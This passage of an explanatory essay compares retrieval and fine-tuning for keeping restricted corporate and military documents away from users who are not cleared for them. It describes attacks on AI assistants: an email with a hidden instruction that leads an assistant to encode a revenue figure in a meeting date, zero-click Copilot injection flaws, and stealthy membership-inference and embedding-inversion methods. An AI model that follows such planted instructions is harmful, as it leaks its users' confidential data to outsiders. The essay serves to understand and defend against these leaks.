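Deletion is similar. Once the company removes a document's passages and embeddings from the index, no later question can retrieve them, so the company doesn't need the tests that Deeb and Roger devised to check whether a model had really forgotten something. But deleting the original file isn't enough if the index still holds a copy. Text from the document may also survive in old answers and conversation histories.

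A retrieval system can also log who asked each question and which documents it put in the prompt. If the company later suspects Ben of leaking the engineering plan, it can list every passage the system retrieved for him. For a model trained on the plan, the log would contain his questions and the answers, but not which documents the answers drew on. Such a log needs an ACL too, because it could reveal that Ana has been asking about a merger.

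To investigate a complaint, an administrator has to see both what a user can find and what the filter is hiding. Azure AI Search has a permission for this that allows searches to ignore the filter. The company should presumably give it to very few people. The indexing program also needs privileged access, because it has to read every document it copies. Microsoft's SharePoint designs restrict the program to chosen sites.

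### What organisations have bought

Built-in filtering of this kind is recent. Until May 2025, developers who used Azure AI Search had to write the permission filter themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that they had to work out who belonged to groups within groups and adjust the program whenever someone's role changed. The service now does this itself, but the feature was still a preview in the May 2026 version, and it doesn't carry over every kind of rule. For example, Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* notes that the service ignores conditions based on a user's attributes. It also supports at most 32 ACL entries per file in ADLS Gen2 and may not enforce entries beyond that limit.

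Early versions had a more serious flaw. If a developer used the application's own service key and forgot to send the user's token, the search returned every document in the index. Because the flaw was in ordinary software, Microsoft could fix it for every customer with one change. Since November 2025, all versions that support ACLs return only public documents when a query has no user token.

US intelligence agencies use retrieval for the same reason, with higher stakes. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems in which an analyst's assistant searches a secure library before a commercial model writes the answer. If every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." With retrieval, an analyst who works on Iraq gets a library of documents about Iraq. If she asks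 about agents in China, the assistant finds nothing, and the model was never trained on the answer.

Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for such libraries, so he has a financial interest in the argument. But it follows from the way training works, so readers don't have to take his word for it. The sales figures are harder to interpret. Ask Sage, which lets government users query commercial models and draw on their own restricted data, had 14,000 subscribing teams in 27 US agencies in April 2026, though its founder said that new government subscriptions had levelled off since January. BigBear.ai, a defence analytics company, had bought Ask Sage for $250 million in November 2025.

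These figures show that agencies will pay for retrieval, but not how many considered training a model and decided against it. Bhatt and colleagues mention that business groups have said fear of leaks holds back their use of AI tools, but that is a reason for caution with either method. Microsoft sells both retrieval and fine-tuning (through Copilot Tuning), so presumably at least some large companies want both.

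### What training does better

Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German that keeping secrets out of a model is "kind of a Catch-22". The model can't do its job without being trained on information that some of its users shouldn't see. Retrieval eases this problem, but it works best when the answer is in a few passages that resemble the question. If Ana asks why the company's projects tend to run late, the answer may be spread over hundreds of reports, none of which discusses lateness in general.

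Bhatt and colleagues prefer fine-tuning for specialist knowledge, citing a case study on agriculture by Balaguer and colleagues (2024). Results from farming may not carry over to a company's internal files, and models have changed a great deal since then. The saving from the shorter prompts that fine-tuning allows is easier to estimate. If retrieval adds five passages of 400 tokens to every prompt, that adds 2,000 tokens per question, which comes to 20 million a day for 10,000 questions. A model with the material in its weights could do without most of them.

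The experiment with cities under code names is also evidence in favour of training. GPT-3.5 often identified the cities after fine-tuning but not from statements in its prompt, at least without reasoning step by step. A company would want this ability if it hopes a model will find patterns across its files. Current models can take longer prompts and usually reason before they answer, so the gap between fine-tuning and prompting may well be smaller now.

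However, a model doesn't always recall what it was trained on, as the wrong answers from Khalifa and colleagues' model showed. With retrieval, the model can copy the answer from a passage in its prompt, although the search may fail to find the right passage. Retrieval also makes information easier to update. If Chloe gets a raise, the company changes one line of the pay file, and Dev sees the new figure once the search index is updated. A fine-tuned model would keep giving the old salary until the next training run.

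How much a company gives up by choosing retrieval depends on its permissions. If nearly all its useful documents are open to everyone, it can train on them without breaking any ACL, and it gets the shorter prompts and the house style. If the valuable documents have many different ACLs, the rule that users must be cleared for every training document leaves little to train on or few people who can use the model. Most companies have some of both. Ours could fine-tune a model on the handbook and its standard templates, let everyone use it, and retrieve the other three documents for those who may read them. Bhatt and colleagues allow this combination, and would also switch to a general public model whenever someone in the conversation, such as a customer receiving an email, isn't cleared for the fine-tuned one.

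### Classified files at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has begun to reconsider its rule that models may read classified data but not train on it. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that officials were discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on this data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises that report, some commercial models already answered questions in classified settings, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but did not learn from the data. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights.

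Training a model on its own data appeals to the Pentagon for the same reason it appeals to a company. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified data could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of. Under the plan, a copy of a model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and the AI company's staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. Officials meant to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

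Engadget also reports a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that training on classified data carries risks. The precautions in the plan mostly protect the data from outsiders. They don't separate people inside the military who have different clearances or work on different projects. If all of them used one trained model, an officer could draw on reports from a compartment she has never joined. The Pentagon could avoid this by clearing every user for everything in the training set, which is the expensive remedy that Anderson's panel wanted the Air Force to give up in 1972. Alternatively, it could train a separate model for each compartment, but each model would then have less training data.

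No public report appears to confirm that this training has begun. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's listed purposes, which were to synthesise data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions. A model can do all of these by reading data, without being trained on it. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. OpenAI said that data on the platform stays within the government's systems and doesn't train its "public or commercial models", according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). That wording doesn't rule out using the data to train a model built only for the military.

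Retrieval also lets an organisation switch models and leave its documents where they are. After a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Pentagon began replacing them. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael now wants several models available at once, because the best one changes so often. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on its classified files, it would have had to train each replacement on those files too, and then decide what to do with the old weights.

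Retrieval with per-user permissions depends on correct labels. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", and ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents. An Air Force notice in August had described high error rates and frequent overclassification, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A permission filter also enforces wrong labels, so an analyst may never find a harmless report that somebody marked Top Secret. Once an official corrects the label and the index is updated, she can retrieve the report. Marking a secret too low is a worse mistake if the Pentagon trains a model on its files, because the secret would stay in the weights after the label was corrected.

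## What still leaks when documents are retrieved instead of learned?

A permission filter keeps the pay file out of Ben's prompt only if the file's ACL is right, and it protects only the documents themselves. A retrieval system also produces embeddings, stored answers, draft emails and conversation logs. Any of these can contain restricted material, and none has an ACL unless someone adds one. Ordinary permission checks can stop most of these leaks, but not all.

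### Permissions that were already too broad

Suppose somebody shared the folder containing the pay file with the whole company two years ago and forgot about it. Ben has been able to open the file ever since, but he has never come across it. When he asks the assistant what a senior engineer earns, the filter correctly lets the passage through because the ACL includes "everyone", and Ben reads Chloe's salary.

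Microsoft calls this oversharing and lists it among the most common risks of deploying Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, because Copilot shows people whatever they already have permission to see. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* relays a 2024 Business Insider report that Copilot had let customers see personnel documents and chief executives' emails. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, says the usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed for years. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sells software to police AI agents, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access, but the article gives no details.

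The law firm Troutman (2025) writes that many organisations rely on "security by obscurity", meaning that people could open sensitive files but don't know where to look. Ben would need about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to spend a minute on each of a company's 100,000 files. The assistant searches them all in seconds.

Many companies seem to know that their permissions are in a poor state. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey in which two thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of those, 73%, or about half of all organisations surveyed, gave the exposure of internal confidential information as a reason. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such worries.

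A permission check can't fix this leak, because it is already enforcing the ACL as written. Somebody has to notice that "everyone" is a mistake, and Bhatt and colleagues leave detecting wrong ACLs to future work. Microsoft suggests an optional pilot in which a few employees use Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites, so that the company can find oversharing before all employees have the assistant. Once an administrator corrects the pay file's ACL and the index reflects the change, the assistant will no longer retrieve the file for Ben. If the company had trained a model on the file, correcting the ACL would not change the model's answers.

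### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails they had labelled confidential, although they had set a data-loss prevention rule to block this. An error in the code had let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the first reports came on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

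ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The known facts support this, since the emails in question were ones the user had written. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a notice on an IT support page of England's National Health Service said that only the people who wrote the affected emails could see them, and that no patient data was exposed.

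Microsoft's further claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, since the software failed to apply a customer's policy to two folders. The ACL determined who could read an email, and the label determined whether Copilot could process it. Only the label check failed, but a summary of a confidential email can still end up in a document that other people read. As with the missing-token flaw in Azure AI Search, Microsoft could fix the fault for every customer by changing ordinary software.

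Office365ITPros then tested the repaired rule with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot withheld the contents but replied that it had found an internal reference it could not disclose. This did no harm because the tester had written the email. But if Dev asked about a merger and got the same reply, he would know that confidential material about it existed. An ACL filter that runs before the search avoids this, because nothing from the memo reaches the assistant.

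### Rebuilding text from embeddings

A method called embedding inversion can turn the embeddings in a search index back into text, though organisations often assume this is impossible. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests a version that Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker then computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between it and the original embedding to improve the guess. In these tests, this correction step ran up to five times.

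Elaasar and Lopes used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text exactly, apart from capitalization and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

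The health-related prompts were questions and instructions about health, not patient records, and they may have been easier to reconstruct because many used stock phrases. Even inexact reconstructions were usually close. Average similarity to the original was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of ordinary prose. But the researchers didn't measure whether names and numbers, the details that matter in a pay file, were reproduced correctly. A reconstruction that gave Chloe's salary as 72,100 instead of 71,200 might still score very well.

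Company passages are often several hundred tokens long, which should make exact recovery much harder. But Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their strongest setting, so the figures in the table aren't an upper limit. Training both of the attack's models against OpenAI's embeddings also took only about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

The attacker needs the embeddings. According to an overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every published attack it covers also requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Model access is easy to get when the model is commercial, because anyone can pay to use it. The embeddings are much harder to get, since Dev's chat window doesn't show them.

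An ordinary permission check can therefore fix this leak, if the company treats each embedding as a copy of its passage and gives it the same ACL. That ACL has to apply everywhere the embeddings are stored, including in caches, in backups and at any outside firm that hosts the index. A thief who copies an index that also contains the passages can read them without inverting the embeddings, so inversion adds the most risk when a company has kept only the embeddings because it thought they were safe.

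Other defences change the embeddings themselves. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a scheme that multiplies them all by a secret number s, and explains why it fails. The attacker only has to divide each embedding e by its length:

s·e / |s·e| = e / |e| (for s > 0)

For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), and dividing that by its length, 35, also gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding random noise works better than secret scaling, but it blurs the meaning that the search engine relies on and only makes recovery less likely.

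Inversion is less of a threat to the pay file than extraction from weights, because Ben would have to break into the index to attempt it. To try extracting a salary from a trained model, he only needs permission to ask it questions.

### Asking whether a document is in the store

Someone with only a chat window can still test whether a store contains a particular document. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 30 natural questions that were hard to answer without the document, then put them to the assistant and counted the correct answers. In one test with the small model Gemma-2-2B, the method identified the stored documents almost perfectly. It cost less than two cents per document.

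Thirty questions can be enough to tell whether a document is in the store. For example, an assistant might answer 90% of them correctly when the document is there and 50% when it isn't. An attacker who concludes that the document is stored only after at least 23 correct answers will recognise a stored document 99% of the time and be wrong about an absent one about once in 400 tries. The method fails when the model already knows the answers from its original training, because it then scores well whether or not the document is stored.

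Earlier attacks often asked the assistant outright to repeat or confirm its context, which made them easy to spot. A detector based on GPT-4o flagged more than 90% of the queries in five of the six earlier attacks that Naseh and colleagues tested, but only 1.2% of the queries in their own attack. Their attack also performed much better than most membership tests on the pretraining data of large models. They point out that a retrieval system puts the document itself in the prompt, so the attacker doesn't depend on faint traces in the weights.

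However, the search in this experiment covered the whole store for every user. If a permission filter ran before the search, Ben's 30 questions about the merger memo would get the same answers as if the memo didn't exist. He could confirm the presence only of documents he is allowed to read. Filtering after the search is weaker, because the shortened list of results leaks some information. A permission check can therefore remove this leak, but it can't be applied to a membership test on weights that all users share.

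Some document stores, such as one behind a help desk that any customer can question, have no per-user permissions. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called Mirabel. An attacker's questions usually match one document very closely and the others much less. When Mirabel detects this pattern, it hides the document. The defence is probabilistic, because an honest customer with a precise question about one document can produce the same pattern and may then lose the passage she needs.

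Even filtering first may leak a little information if the search engine also matches keywords. Such engines give rare words more weight, often using log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the word. Suppose "Falcon" occurs in only one of the company's 1,000 documents, and Ben may read that document. The word's weight is about 6.9. If Ana then stores nine restricted memos about a Project Falcon, the weight falls to about 4.6, which could change the order of Ben's results. He would learn very little from this, but it violates noninterference. The engine can avoid the leak by counting only the documents that Ben may read, though this takes more computation.

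### Caches, logs and memory

To save time, an assistant may store its answers and reuse them when somebody asks the same question. Suppose Ana asks, "Are we planning a merger?" and Dev types the same words an hour later. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, Dev gets Ana's answer, even if it draws on documents Dev isn't allowed to read. The permission filter never runs, because the assistant doesn't search the documents again. Such a cache is the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise.

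The remedy is the one that ADEPT used for new files. A stored answer should be open only to people who may read every document that was in the prompt:

readers(answer) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Only Ana can then receive an answer based on the merger memo, while Ana, Ben and Chloe can share one based on the handbook and the plan. The system must check the current ACLs each time it reuses an answer. If someone fails the check, the system should behave as if the answer weren't there, including by taking the usual time to respond. Otherwise Dev could learn from an unusually quick refusal that somebody had already asked about a merger.

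The formula doesn't cover what people type. If Ana writes "We're buying our main competitor, so draft me a timetable", the secret is in her question, and no document's ACL applies to it. The safest default is to keep the conversation and everything derived from it private to her. The same default applies to the logs of full prompts that engineers use to investigate faults, since a prompt about salaries may contain part of the pay file.

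Some assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If Ben asks for a summary of the engineering plan in March and moves to sales in April, the filter will keep the plan out of his searches, but the assistant may still have the summary in its notes. The assistant needs to store a list of sources with each note and check their ACLs again before using the note. This becomes awkward when an assistant condenses months of conversations into one profile. If the profile draws on 40 documents and Ben loses access to one, the system has to discard the profile or rewrite it from the other 39.

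Either is much easier than retraining an adapter, because a note is a piece of text that software can find, check and delete.

### Who will read the answer?

A retrieval system can check Ana's permissions correctly and still leak information to Ben if he receives what the assistant writes for her. Bhatt and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. Ben could email Ana to ask for a meeting date, and hide in the email an instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest the matching date. When Ana asks her assistant to draft a reply, it reads the email, finds that the revenue is $7 million and proposes 7 May. The reply looks ordinary to Ana, so she approves it and unknowingly tells Ben the revenue.

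Human review doesn't help here, because the draft contains nothing suspicious. A filter on incoming emails also has trouble, because Ana's finance manager might send an honest request for the same figure, and the two requests differ only in who is asking. Some systems fix the assistant's steps in advance so that text in an email can't change them, but Bhatt and colleagues say this attack still gets through.

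The proposed solution is to check the permissions of everyone involved before any document enters the prompt. If the sender of an email may not read the revenue report, the figure isn't in the prompt when the assistant replies, so the assistant can't encode it in a date. The check covers everyone copied in on an email and everyone who can read a shared document, since they will all see what the assistant writes. It also has to cover documents retrieved earlier in the conversation. If Ana asks about the merger and then says "Now reply to Ben", the merger memo may still be in the prompt.

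This is an ordinary permission check that covers more people, but it makes the assistant less useful. The table shows what the assistant could use when it writes for Ana without asking for her consent.

| Who will read the text | Documents the assistant may use |
|---|---|
| Ana | All four |
| Ana and Ben | Handbook, engineering plan |
| Ana and Dev | Handbook, pay file |
| Ana, Ben and Dev | Handbook |
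| Ana and an outside customer | None |

The set of documents the assistant can use stays the same or shrinks with each added recipient. If each recipient could read half of Ana's documents, and their permissions were unrelated, five recipients would leave her with about 3% of them (0.5⁵). Colleagues who email each other usually have similar permissions, so the typical loss is smaller. The loss is greatest for messages to people outside the company, where the assistant can often use only public knowledge.

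The rule also blocks some legitimate messages. Suppose Ben asks Ana what his own salary will be next year. The figure is in the pay file, which he isn't allowed to read. Ana can tell him, but the assistant can't draft the reply unless she consents to its use of the file. Asking for consent is better than asking her to review the draft, because a request to use the revenue report for an email about a meeting would look odd to her. But if the assistant asks 20 times a day, she may stop reading the requests. The protection then depends on her attention and is no longer deterministic.

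Outsiders can sometimes obtain information without the user replying to them. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain information from connected apps and files by sending the user an email, without the user clicking on anything. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a later flaw that needed a single click, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports three that needed none, all since patched. In such attacks, the assistant reads only what its user may read, but a stranger influences what it does with that information. The rule about participants helps only if the system counts the sender of every email in the prompt as a participant, even when the user doesn't intend to reply.

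Fine-tuning makes it harder to withhold a document from a particular audience. A retrieval system can leave the document out of a single reply, but a company that has fine-tuned a model on it has to switch to another model.

### Conclusions from permitted documents

Ben is allowed to read both the handbook and the engineering plan, which together hint at the merger. If he asks the assistant why the customer database is changing format, it can retrieve a passage from each and suggest that the company may be preparing for a merger. Ben has then learned what the company wanted only Ana to know, even though every permission check worked correctly.

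No ordinary check can prevent this, because each document is permitted and neither contains the secret. The company could add a rule that the two passages must never appear in the same prompt, but Ben could ask about them separately and combine the answers himself. The company would also have to anticipate the combination, and 10,000 documents form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. The reliable remedy is to restrict one of the documents further, which would mean taking the plan away from an engineer who needs it.

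People could always draw such conclusions, and an analyst with enough time might have reached this one without AI. Bargury told John that companies had counted on friction to deter curious employees, and that agents don't get tired. He was talking about files with the wrong permissions, but the point applies here too. An assistant that searches repeatedly and follows up on what it finds could connect documents that Ben would never have thought to read together.

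Retrieval limits the problem in one respect, because it can combine only documents that Ben may read. A model trained on everything could also draw on the pay file.

### Training on the conversations

A company that uses retrieval to keep restricted documents out of its model can still train the model on them by accident. Conversation logs are attractive training data because they show what employees ask and which answers they find useful. When Dev asks about salaries, the log may record his question, the passages retrieved from the pay file and the answer. If the company fine-tunes the shared model on that log, it trains the model on those passages too, and Ben can try to extract the salaries.

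The logs may even be more dangerous than the original file, because the pay file states Chloe's salary once, while the log may repeat it every time Dev looks it up. In the tests by Noor and colleagues, repetition made details much easier to extract, so the restricted facts people look up most often would probably be the most exposed.

Troutman notes that Microsoft has repeatedly assured customers that it doesn't use their prompts, Copilot's responses or the data Copilot retrieves to train the foundation models behind it. That addresses the fear that one company's secrets could reach another through Microsoft's models, but a company could still export its own logs and train its own model on them. The search engine is also a risk, because if the company trains a ranking model on everyone's searches, Ana's questions about the merger could change the order of Ben's results.

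An ordinary permission check can prevent this leak if it runs before training. The company can apply Bhatt and colleagues' clearance rule to a conversation by checking the ACLs of the documents retrieved for it, provided the log lists them. For a model that all four employees use, only conversations that drew on the handbook alone would pass. Even in those, Ana may have typed something about the merger while asking about staff shares. Unless the company can rule that out, it should not train on her conversations.

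The check has to happen before training, because deleting a conversation from the log afterwards doesn't remove it from the model.
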